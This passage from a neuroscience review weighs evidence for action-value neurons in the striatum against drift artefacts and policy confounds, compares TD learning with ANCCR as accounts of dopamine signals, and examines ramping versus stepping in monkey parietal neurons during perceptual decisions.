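√[(1 + ρ_x ρ_y) ÷ (1 − ρ_x ρ_y)].

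If both correlations are 0.9, the factor is 3.1. A threshold of 2 then works like a threshold of 0.65, which unrelated series exceed about half the time.

This formula does not include the number of trials, so a longer experiment of the same kind does not reduce false positives. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false positives did not fall. The problem is worse than the formula suggests for neurons whose activity follows a random walk, because a random walk never settles around a fixed level. In theory, false positives among these neurons become more common as trials accumulate, since the weight needed for significance keeps shrinking.

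Real neurons drift enough for this to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein matched the simulated sessions with recordings of 89 motor cortex neurons from a monkey doing an unrelated task, and 36% of the neurons passed as action-value neurons. So did 23% of recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. In the rat basal ganglia, the group of deep structures that includes the striatum, 43% of neurons passed when matched to sessions that the rats had never experienced.

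One group of researchers had noticed the problem and tried to correct for it in two studies. One study compared its results with those from spike counts shuffled within each block, and the other added the counts from preceding trials as regressors. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that unrelated neurons still passed both tests, because neither method removes all the slow drift. They also tried repeating each block and discarding neurons whose firing differed between the two repeats, but 18% of random-walk neurons still passed, compared with the 2% expected by chance. The problem also arises outside studies of reward. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

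### A learner without values

Controlling for drift would show that a neuron's activity is related to the task, but the neuron might still encode something other than an action value. An animal can learn to choose well without estimating what either action is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that keeps a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−W)). After each trial,

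W ← W + α(2R − 1)(a − Pr(1)),

where α is the learning rate, R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the agent chose action 1 and 0 otherwise. With W = 0 and α = 0.17, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises W by 0.085 and an unrewarded one lowers it by the same amount. Reward simply makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. Nothing in the rule stands for the expected reward of either action, yet the agent mastered all four blocks in 228 trials on average.

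Fitting Q-learning to this agent's choices produces a Q₁ and a Q₂ whether or not the agent has any action values. These fitted values correlate with the policy. When the agent favours action 1, Q₁ tends to be high and Q₂ low. A neuron that encodes the policy should therefore have two weights of opposite sign, and the standard test should label it a policy neuron. But in the simulations, the test labelled only 14% of policy neurons correctly and labelled 38% as action-value neurons.

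The test wrongly treats a correlation that isn't significant as no correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise leaves each of a policy neuron's two weights with an independent 50% chance of being significant. Both weights will be significant in 25% of such neurons. In another 50%, exactly one will be, and the test will label these action-value neurons because it failed to detect their other correlation.

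Many studies add the animal's choice as a third regressor, but in the simulations this lowered false positives only from 38% to 36%. The recorded choice reveals only part of the policy, because an animal may press the left lever on a given trial whether its probability of doing so is 0.6 or 0.95.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein searched the literature and found 22 papers that related activity in the striatum to action values. Only six of these reported action values separately from other decision variables, and all six used blocks of trials.

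### Borrowing values from other days

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a session-permutation test for reanalysing existing recordings. An action-value neuron should track the values from its own session better than the values from sessions on other days. The researcher therefore regresses the neuron's spike counts on the values from many other sessions. These regressions keep the neuron's actual drift but use values unrelated to its activity, so they show how large t can get without any real connection. The neuron passes only if the t from its own session is more extreme than 95% of those from the other sessions.

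The session permutation test was applied to 214 neurons from the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring part of the basal ganglia, recorded in three phases of a task. With a stricter significance level of 0.01, the standard regression classified 32% as action-value neurons. Session permutation reduced this to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

The test also detected only 29% of simulated action-value neurons, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's reviewers worried that it could miss a true representation. The reviewers also objected to the choice of recordings, because the team that made them had reported few action-value neurons in those areas. Data from the dorsal striatum, where other studies had reported more, were not publicly available. The result therefore undermines the original count but does not show that the striatum lacks action values, and Elber-Dorozko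 and Loewenstein did not claim that the striatum lacks them.

For new experiments, they recommended varying the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial. In their proposed design, a colour tells the animal which of four pairs of probabilities applies. Once the animal has learned all four, the researcher regresses the spike counts on the reward probabilities themselves. These are uncorrelated between neighbouring trials, so ρ_x is zero and the factor in the formula above is 1, however much the neuron's firing drifts. Using fitted values instead would bring the problem back, because they change slowly even when the colours are mixed.

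Random mixing does not separate action values from policy. For that, the researcher can replace the two regressors with their sum and difference, since

b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(Q₁ + Q₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(Q₁ − Q₂).

An action-value neuron has weight on both the sum and the difference of Q₁ and Q₂, whereas a policy neuron (b₂ = −b₁) has weight only on the difference and a state neuron (b₂ = b₁) only on the sum. Identifying an action-value neuron therefore requires two significant results, while the standard test counts one nonsignificant result as evidence. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated only if Q₁ and Q₂ have equal variance, which an experimenter can arrange for reward probabilities but not for fitted values.

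| Test | Simulated action-value neurons that pass | Random-walk neurons that pass | Policy neurons that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression on fitted values | 42% | 42% | 38% |
| Session permutation | 29% | about 10% | not tested |
| Random mixing, each reward probability separately | 59% | 8.5% | not tested |
| Random mixing, sum and difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% |

When the alternative is drift, the likelihood ratio of a pass rises from 1 under the standard test to about 3 with session permutation and 7 with random mixing. In the last row, the ratio against policy neurons is about 6, so an experiment supports action values over policy only if clearly more than 5% of neurons pass. The reviewers pointed out that the design requires animals that have finished learning, so researchers can't use it to study values while they change.

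### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) with recordings from their own earlier experiments. Most came from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze, with electrodes in three parts of the striatum, four areas of frontal cortex and the hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues used session permutation and three other tests. All four compare the real data with surrogate data, which are artificial series that keep the slow changes but break any link between neuron and task. One test uses pseudosessions, made by redrawing the experiment's random events under the original rules. This method performed best in Harris's simulations, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses it for a large set of mouse recordings. It is harder to apply to action values because they depend on the animal's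 choices as well as the experimenter's randomisation, so Shin and colleagues simulated the choices with a fitted learning model. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes another approach for experiments in which what the subject encounters depends on its earlier actions.

The remaining two tests use a Fourier transform to break each neuron's series of spike counts into waves, then randomise the timing of each wave while keeping its size. The resulting surrogate neuron has the same autocorrelation as the real one, meaning its activity on one trial predicts its activity on later trials equally well. One of these two tests also preserves the distribution of spike counts.

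All four tests identified about 5% of simulated unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, the expected false-positive rate. On the real recordings, pseudosessions and both Fourier tests found significant numbers of action-value neurons in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation generally found fewer, but still more than chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

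Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for their experiment. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm always switched sides between blocks. The values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions, depending on which side was better first. A real action-value neuron will also correlate strongly with the values from other days, so its correlation with the values from its own session does not stand out. The argument is sound, but it does not show that all the neurons lost under session permutation were real action-value neurons. Session permutation also controls for changes that recur in every session, such as an animal's falling motivation. Randomising the waves of the neuron's activity destroys these shared trends, so the Fourier tests may count them as value signals. Shin and colleagues suggest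 that such shared changes explain why somewhat more neurons passed the pseudosession test than passed session permutation.

Shin and colleagues' check on unrelated neurons was also easier to pass than the one Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein set. Each simulated neuron's underlying rate kept 80% of its deviation from one trial to the next, so the correlation fell to about 0.1 after ten trials, a quarter of a block. On these neurons, even the ordinary t-test gave only a little over 10% false positives, where 5% was expected, and adding earlier spike counts as regressors removed the excess. The same correction had failed on random walks. The published reviews show that all three reviewers of an early version asked for simulated neurons with more realistic long-range correlations. The team replied that it had tried and failed to reproduce these correlations, probably because real neurons drift on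 many timescales at once. The Fourier tests avoid part of this difficulty by using each real neuron's autocorrelation, although the reviewers noted small errors at the ends of a session.

The best evidence in the reply is that session permutation, the critics' own test, still finds more value-related neurons than expected by chance in several areas. The test may be too strict, in which case it undercounts these neurons, but drift alone is no longer a good explanation for all of them.

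### Value or policy

The reply is weaker on the second confound. Shin and colleagues regressed activity on the sum and the difference of the fitted values and found neurons with every combination of responses. Depending on the area, 26 to 63% of the neurons that responded to an action value also responded to the sum, and 13 to 43% to the difference. At most 23% responded to an action value alone. Shin and colleagues conclude that neurons mix these variables in continuously varying proportions.

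In the rats, signals for the sum of the action values were stronger than signals for their difference in every area, which counts against the idea that the neurons encode only policy. However, this does not show that they encode action values. An actor-critic, another standard learning algorithm, learns one value for the overall situation and a separate strength for each action, so it would produce signals related to both the sum and the difference without computing the expected reward of any action. In the ventral striatum and all four frontal areas, signals for the sum and difference were more prominent than signals for single action values.

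Shin and colleagues' reviewers doubted that this approach could settle the question. Q₁ and Q₂ can be calculated from their sum and difference, and vice versa, so linear regression cannot determine which pair a neuron represents. One reviewer thought there was no meaningful distinction. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had already answered a similar objection. They accept that a policy carries information about values, but point out that researchers cite action-value neurons as evidence that the brain explicitly computes action values and uses them to choose. If an algorithm without action values predicts the same neurons, they are not evidence for that claim. This seems right. The recordings support the claim that information about value is present, but the dispute is about the role that information plays.

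Later experiments have strengthened the evidence that value-related signals exist, but have not shown which algorithm produces them. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, recorded 5,109 striatal units in eight mice and judged significance against surrogate data that preserved slow correlations. They classified 20.2% of the units as encoding action values. The share ranged from 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens to 27.3% in the middle portion of the dorsal striatum, which supports the reviewers' complaint about where Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had looked. Activity in the dorsal striatum also carried information about the value of the action the mouse did not choose, as an action-value code requires. But Q-learning, an actor-critic and a value-free policy learner fitted the mice's choices about equally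 well, and the team could not tell them apart even in simulated data. The team used Q-learning for convenience, so a policy learner could still account for the neurons classified as encoding action values.

*Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports recordings from 125 neurons in two monkeys that accepted or declined objects with different rewards. A representative neuron fired more for more valuable objects, but only when the monkey was about to accept. This pattern matches a chosen value, the value of the option the animal takes, rather than an action value, which should be present whether or not the monkey accepts.

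A habit of repeating earlier choices is another possible explanation for apparent action-value signals. Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, compared 13 models of how mice chose between turning a wheel left or right. Five fitted equally well, including a form of Q-learning in which the value of the unchosen side decays. They used the simplest of the five, which adds a running average of past choices to a running average of which side the rewards favoured. Past choices had more than three times the influence of rewards. Using session permutation on populations of neurons, they could not reliably decode the reward variable from activity before the signal to move in any area, including the dorsomedial striatum. They could decode the choice-history variable, but only from the front part of the secondary motor cortex. The striatal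 result is weak evidence that the reward variable is absent there, because it comes from nine sessions in mice whose choices depended little on reward.

Lebedeva and colleagues also suppressed the same part of motor cortex. When they did this while the mice were choosing, the mice responded more slowly and were less likely to repeat their previous choice. Suppressing it after the outcome had no clear effect on the accuracy of the mice's choices or how often they repeated them. The area therefore contributes to the choice itself. But suppression also weakened the influence of past rewards on choices, so the intervention did not isolate the choice-history variable found in the recordings.

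## Dopamine in mice and two rival theories of learning

The human brain scans located signals that behave like prediction errors, but they could not show whether dopamine carries them. More direct evidence comes from recordings of the midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea that dopamine carries prediction errors to a 1997 paper in which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared such recordings from macaques with a learning algorithm. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived or when a cue announced a reward. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. During training, the response moved from the reward to the cue.

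Since then, researchers have changed what rats and mice learn by switching their dopamine neurons on and off, but they still disagree about the algorithm.

### Errors that move back in time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces one error per trial, so it cannot explain why a response moves within a trial. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, applies the same idea from moment to moment. It treats each moment as a state, s, and gives each state a value, V(s). This is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. As the learner moves from one state to the next, it computes the TD error

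δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds a fraction α of this error to V(s_t). Here r_t is the reward at that step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the value of later rewards.

Suppose a trial has three steps: a cue appears, a short delay begins, and a reward of 1 arrives. In this example, γ is 1, α is 0.5, and every value starts at zero. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so we assume the value of waiting for it stays at zero. The three errors are V(cue) − 0, V(delay) − V(cue) and 1 − V(delay).

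| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The reward on trial 1 raises the value of the delay to 0.5. On trial 2 the start of the delay therefore produces an error of 0.5, which raises the cue's value to 0.25. On trial 3 the cue produces an error. The last two rows match the recordings from trained monkeys.

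### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed a rival algorithm called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations, pronounced "anchor"). A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue, whereas an ANCCR learner waits for an important event, such as a reward, and then searches its memory for what came before it. The algorithm has four main steps.

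1. At each reward, update an estimate of how often the cue precedes rewards, and subtract how often the cue would have been in recent memory anyway.
2. Convert this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule: P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(cue).
3. Combine the backward and forward associations into a weighted sum, the net contingency.
4. Adjust the net contingency for what other events already explain.

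The backward and forward associations can differ greatly. If a cue precedes every reward but occurs ten times as often as rewards, P(cue | reward) is 1 while P(reward | cue) is 0.1.

In this theory, dopamine signals the adjusted net contingency, which marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. Sugar matters to a mouse from the start, so it triggers dopamine. Once the mouse has learned that a cue reliably precedes sugar, the cue triggers dopamine too. The cue also helps explain the sugar, so the response to the sugar shrinks. When the association is strong enough, a missing reward itself counts as an event, and dopamine dips.

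In simulations, Jeong and colleagues also reproduced the effects of reward size and probability and several other standard results. They concluded that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only where the two theories make similar predictions. If so, the likelihood ratio between TD learning and ANCCR in those experiments is close to 1.

### Why switching dopamine on and off did not settle it

*The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes the evidence from before optogenetics as largely, if not entirely, correlational. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so researchers can excite or silence them with a laser at a precise moment.

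The best-known experiment used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then accompanies the tone before the same food, the rat learns little about the light. In TD learning, this happens because the tone already predicts the food, so no error drives learning. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, Steinberg and colleagues showed that exciting dopamine neurons in rats restored the learning that blocking normally prevents.

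Many other experiments support the same conclusion. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that stimulating dopamine neurons teaches animals to press levers and prevents them from unlearning old associations, while inhibiting the neurons makes animals avoid a place. In *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice kept pressing a lever for stimulation even when doing so also brought a foot shock. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that when mice made visual choices, their learning depended on the dopamine signal after the outcome, which resembled a prediction error, and not on the earlier signal, which resembled a predicted value.

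These experiments establish that dopamine has a causal role in learning, but both theories predict that role, and intervening on a signal can distinguish two algorithms only if they predict different results. In TD learning, the laser adds a positive number to δ, which raises the value of whatever came before. In ANCCR, extra dopamine marks the food as an event that still needs explaining, so the rat looks back for a cause and finds the light.

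The same difficulty arises within TD learning. In one experiment, researchers excited dopamine neurons as a cue appeared, and mice licked in anticipation only if the cue normally preceded a reward. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this result with two TD models, one in which the cue's value drives licking and one in which the error does. The error depends partly on the cue's value, so even in the second model, stimulation produces little licking to a worthless cue. The result therefore doesn't settle whether licking depends on value or directly on dopamine, although it seems to show that it depends on value.

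More specific interventions have challenged simple TD models. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events follow one another. Model-free TD learning, which stores only values, predicts that the earlier cues will gain value. Instead, the rats associated those cues with the specific events that followed, and the cues did not gain value.

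Jeong and colleagues trained mice on two cues in sequence, followed by a reward, and inhibited their dopamine neurons between the second cue and the reward. Their TD simulation predicted that the mice would learn nothing and that dopamine would fall at the first cue. ANCCR predicted slower but largely intact learning. Every mouse learned, and dopamine came to rise at the first cue.

### The choice of states

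The two-cue experiment was one of eleven tests that Jeong and colleagues designed so that the two theories' predictions would differ. In the simplest, mice new to the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. Under TD learning, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Under ANCCR it should grow, and it grew in every mouse. In another test, a cue sometimes appeared again before the first cue's reward arrived. In a standard TD model, the repeated cue means that the reward is further away, so dopamine should dip. It rose instead, although less than for an ordinary cue.

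Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every TD model, because researchers can choose a model's states. TD learning makes no definite prediction until someone specifies, for example, whether the gap between trials has its own value. Jeong and colleagues considered this freedom a weakness that makes the theory unfalsifiable at present.

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a researcher who favours TD learning uses the same point to defend it, arguing that TD learning is a broad class of models and that the eleven tests covered only simple members of it. He also doubts that looking backward separates the theories, since a TD learner also uses a reward to correct the values of earlier states. In his view, the main difference is that TD learning stores expected reward at every moment, while ANCCR stores how often cues precede rewards.

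His laboratory had tested a property that all TD errors share. Apart from the reward itself, the error follows the change in value, so a sudden rise in value should produce a brief burst. Mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward, and the researchers teleported them forwards or backwards. Dopamine rose briefly after forward jumps and fell briefly after backward ones. Jeong and colleagues had reported that ANCCR reproduces this experiment, but he found that the signals from their code did not match the data. He also points out that a missing reward lowers dopamine more if its chance was 90% than if it was 10%. TD learning predicts this directly, whereas ANCCR needs extra assumptions.

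ANCCR has also had successes. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as a reward approaches, which is puzzling if it signals surprise. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) used ANCCR to predict that these ramps should appear only when trials follow one another closely, because frequent events shorten the learner's memory. When a tone's changing pitch showed that the reward was getting closer, ramps appeared if the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds but not if it averaged 55. The same pattern appeared in a virtual corridor. TD researchers have several explanations for ramps, including uncertainty about position and lapses of memory, and these now have to account for the effect of the gap between trials.

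### A tenth of the trials

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested how the time between trials affects how fast mice learn. Each mouse heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. The gap between trials was 60 seconds for 19 mice and 600 seconds for another 19. Mice with the short gap needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, while those with the long gap needed 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training. In the smaller number of mice with dopamine recordings, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials with the short gap and 3.6 with the long one.

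ANCCR predicts this proportion. The learner updates P(cue | reward) only at rewards, but it updates the ratio P(reward) ÷ P(cue) continuously. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if both cover the same stretch of past experience. The amount learned per reward, multiplied by the number of rewards per minute, must therefore stay constant:

learning per reward = constant × time between rewards.

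Burke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Mice that had the short gap but only six trials a day still learned slowly, even when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. So neither fewer daily rewards nor more time in the apparatus explains fast learning. Extra tones without rewards did not slow the long-gap mice.

Burke and colleagues separated the spacing of rewards from the spacing of cues by keeping the 60-second gap but rewarding only half the tones. The mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close to the roughly 44 expected if the time between rewards sets the speed of learning, and well below the roughly 91 expected if the time between cues sets it.

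The rule failed at the longest gap. With an hour between trials it predicted learning in 1.3 trials, but the mice took 3.6.

In ordinary TD learning the learning rate is a free setting, so the theory can fit either group but doesn't explain the tenfold difference. Burke and colleagues compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra settings and for which lower scores are better. A TD model that assigns value to the gap between trials scored 445.5, and ANCCR scored 347.2. When they gave the TD model a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards, its score improved to 352.7. That one change removed most of TD learning's disadvantage, though the usual conversion of scores to odds still favours ANCCR by about 16 to 1. Burke and colleagues call the change ad hoc, because a TD learner updates at every moment and has no particular need to track the time between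 rewards. This is a fair objection to TD learning as an explanation of learning speed, but a weaker one to the claim that dopamine signals a TD error, because the error has the same form whatever the learning rate.

The timing of the dips is more direct evidence of what dopamine signals. In the three-step example, the value of the delay is already 0.75 when the reward is due on trial 3, so omitting the reward would give an error of −0.75, while the cue's error is still only 0.25. TD therefore predicts that dips appear no later than cue responses. In six of the mice that received rewards on half the trials, the cue response appeared after 25 unrewarded trials on average and the dip only after 107. ANCCR predicts a late dip because an omission is not meaningful until the association is strong. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a modified TD model might also fit if the animal learns when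 a reward is due only after learning that the cue predicts it. In such a model, the error could no longer move backward gradually.

### Announced and unannounced rewards

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) report a result that favours TD learning. They taught mice that odour A brings water 75% of the time. For some mice, they then added the same amount of water on previously blank trials. For others, they signalled the same extra water with a new odour, C.

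| | Original training | Unannounced extra water | Extra water after odour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of water after A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of water on trials without A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of rewards that A precedes | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Licking after A | high | falls | stays high |
| Dopamine response to A | strong | falls sharply | falls slightly |

ANCCR starts from the share of rewards that A precedes. That share is 50% in both versions, so ANCCR predicts about the same fall in dopamine for both. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, and none produced the observed pattern.

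In TD learning, the response to A is the value just after A appears, discounted by one step, minus the value just before. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment, which raises the value of waiting and so reduces the response to A. When C precedes the extra water, the mouse still has to wait through an odour and a delay, so the value of waiting rises less.

This explanation works only if the TD model has suitable states. A TD model without states for the gap between trials predicted no change in the response to A. One that timed the gap perfectly predicted a fall in both versions. The most successful model assumed that the mouse becomes steadily more confident that the next trial is about to begin. Qian and colleagues also used the TD error to train small recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, on only the sequence of odours and rewards. The networks developed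 similar states without anyone specifying them, which partly answers the criticism that TD modellers choose states to suit the data.

A commentary in the same issue, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that the findings reaffirm TD learning. Qian and colleagues' models also reproduced the results of a related experiment in rats, reported in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024). ANCCR also explains those results.

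In January 2026, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues replied in defence of ANCCR with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argue that mice generalise between cues that precede the same reward. If a mouse treats A and C as partly interchangeable, water after C helps to preserve what it learned about A, while unannounced water weakens it. As evidence, they cite how quickly Qian and colleagues' mice learned about C. Similarly, the recurrent networks' activity after C was nearly identical to their activity after A. The proposal is plausible, but Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues added it to ANCCR after seeing the result, and they accept that neither theory produces generalisation naturally.

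TD researchers have also revised their account. They usually assume that licking reflects a cue's value, but in Qian and colleagues' experiment the mice licked less after cue A even though it predicted as much water as before. Hennig and colleagues therefore propose that the prediction error drives licking directly as well as through learning. The same mice licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to A.

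The January reply also reports new tests. ANCCR updates the backward association only at rewards, so presenting a cue without its reward should suppress licking but leave the memory intact. Rewards that arrive without the cue should erase the memory. Jeong and colleagues taught mice that tones A and B each bring sugar water half the time, then presented A without reward until the mice stopped licking to it. One group heard only A during this phase and later relearned it within a few trials. The other group also heard B, which still brought sugar water half the time. In this group, 40% of the mice never relearned A, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it.

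A rival explanation is that mice keep separate memories for periods when rewards are available and periods when they have stopped. Prediction-error models of this kind imply that presenting A alone, without reward, for several days should preserve the original memory. Jeong and colleagues did this with another group of mice for five days before rewarding B. These mice relearned A slowly, as ANCCR predicts. In another experiment, silencing dopamine neurons for five seconds after B's rewards protected the memory of A. One of the prediction-error models could explain the effect of rewarding B, but not that of silencing the neurons. The recurrent network model that Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference in relearning.

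Qian and colleagues' model predicts that if water followed odour C sooner, waiting would become more valuable and the response to A would fall further. Generalisation between A and C gives no obvious reason for such a fall, so testing this prediction could help to decide between the explanations of their experiment. If generalisation is the explanation, the response to A should instead fall further if C were a light or a sound, which a mouse is less likely to confuse with an odour.

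## Evidence accumulation in the monkey parietal cortex

Learning algorithms change their hidden variables mostly from one trial to the next. The standard algorithm for simple perceptual decisions has a hidden variable that changes within a trial, over a few hundred milliseconds, and does so differently each time. Researchers have looked for this variable mainly in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the macaque parietal cortex where many neurons stay active while the animal plans an eye movement.

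### Moving dots and a running sum

*Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) reviews the usual experiment. A monkey watches a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots move together in one direction, such as left or right, while the rest reappear at random places. The fraction that moves together is called the coherence. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. In one version, it may answer whenever it is ready, and it takes longer and makes more mistakes when the coherence is low.

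The drift-diffusion algorithm explains both effects with a running sum of noisy evidence, x. The sum starts at zero, and in each short time step Δt it changes by

Δx = μΔt + noise,

where the noise is a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ√Δt. The drift μ is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion, and its size grows with the coherence. The monkey chooses right when x reaches an upper bound, B, and left when x reaches −B. For rightward motion, this gives

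probability of a correct choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2μB/σ²))

average decision time = (B/μ) × tanh(μB/σ²).

With B and σ both set to 1, raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 increases correct choices from 73% to 98% and cuts the average time from 0.92 to 0.48.

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, fire at a fairly steady rate that depends on the motion's direction and coherence, and could supply the evidence. LIP neurons behave more like the sum of that evidence. Each has a response field, the part of the visual scene to which it responds. If one target lies there, the neuron's average firing ramps up before the monkey chooses that target and ramps down before it chooses the other. The ramps are steeper when the coherence is higher. When the monkey can choose when to respond, the upward ramps also reach about the same level just before the eye movement, as if they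 had hit a bound.

Many researchers concluded that LIP neurons carry out the algorithm. Huk and Meister objected that the resemblance does not show what drives the ramps or how the rest of the brain uses them.

### Jumps that average to a ramp

A neuron that fires 30 times a second produces only about three spikes in a tenth of a second, too few to show how its rate changes during one decision. Researchers therefore average over many trials, but the average can ramp up even when the rate on each trial does not. For example, if a neuron's rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at 150, 250, 350 and 450 milliseconds on four different trials, the average climbs from 20 to 40 in four smaller steps.

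| Time (ms) | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 300 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 500 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average across trials climbs steadily, although the neuron only fires at 20 or 40 spikes per second. If stronger motion makes the jumps come sooner and closer together, the average also climbs more steeply. The classic finding is therefore about equally likely whether single neurons ramp or jump.

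Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, compared the two possibilities on individual trials. They selected 40 LIP neurons whose firing clearly distinguished the monkey's choices and ramped on average, and fitted two models to each neuron's spikes. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows drift diffusion until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, up or down, at a random time, and the motion affects the direction and timing of the jump. The stepping model scored better in 31 of the 40 neurons on a measure that penalises more flexible models. By the usual standard, the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six.

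Latimer and colleagues left open the possibility that the brain accumulates evidence when it makes decisions. If different neurons jump at different moments of the same trial, their combined activity can still climb gradually. Alternatively, another area might sum the evidence and LIP might register the result.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, argued that the comparison was biased against the ramping model. The motion lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but longer viewing did not make the monkey more accurate. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of the evidence, so it could have started summing at different times on different trials. The stepping model allowed the jump to occur at any time, whereas the ramping model fixed the time at which the ramp began. They also cited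 experiments that replaced the dots with a sequence of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by graded amounts with each shape, which a neuron that jumps only once cannot do.

In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) found another bias. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so when the evidence pointed away from a neuron's response field, the modelled rate sank towards zero. The average rate in the recordings levelled off at about 10 spikes per second instead, and each late spike counted heavily against the model. To test this, they simulated neurons that followed drift diffusion. The analysis identified them correctly in all but one of the simulated datasets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same neurons, the analysis strongly favoured steps.

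The original score therefore shows that steps describe the spikes better than one version of ramping, but it provides little evidence about whether LIP neurons jump. In 2019, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* reported that steps still did better after both models allowed for more realistic spike variability. But a ramping model with a nonzero baseline and a more flexible link between the sum and the firing rate accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did.

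### Many neurons on a single trial

Recording many neurons at once removes the need to average over trials, but it was difficult in LIP, which lies deep in a fold of the cortex. Trautmann, Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, describe a 45-millimetre silicon probe that made it practical by recording from 384 sites at a time. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare recording many neurons at once to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of a single bird.

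Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used the probe in two monkeys and recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time. They reduced the neurons' activity to one number at each moment of a trial by taking a weighted sum. They chose one set of weights to make the sum match a ramp as closely as possible, which might have favoured the expected answer. But they got similar results with weights chosen only to capture the largest shared variation, and with a plain average of the neurons whose response fields contained the target on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

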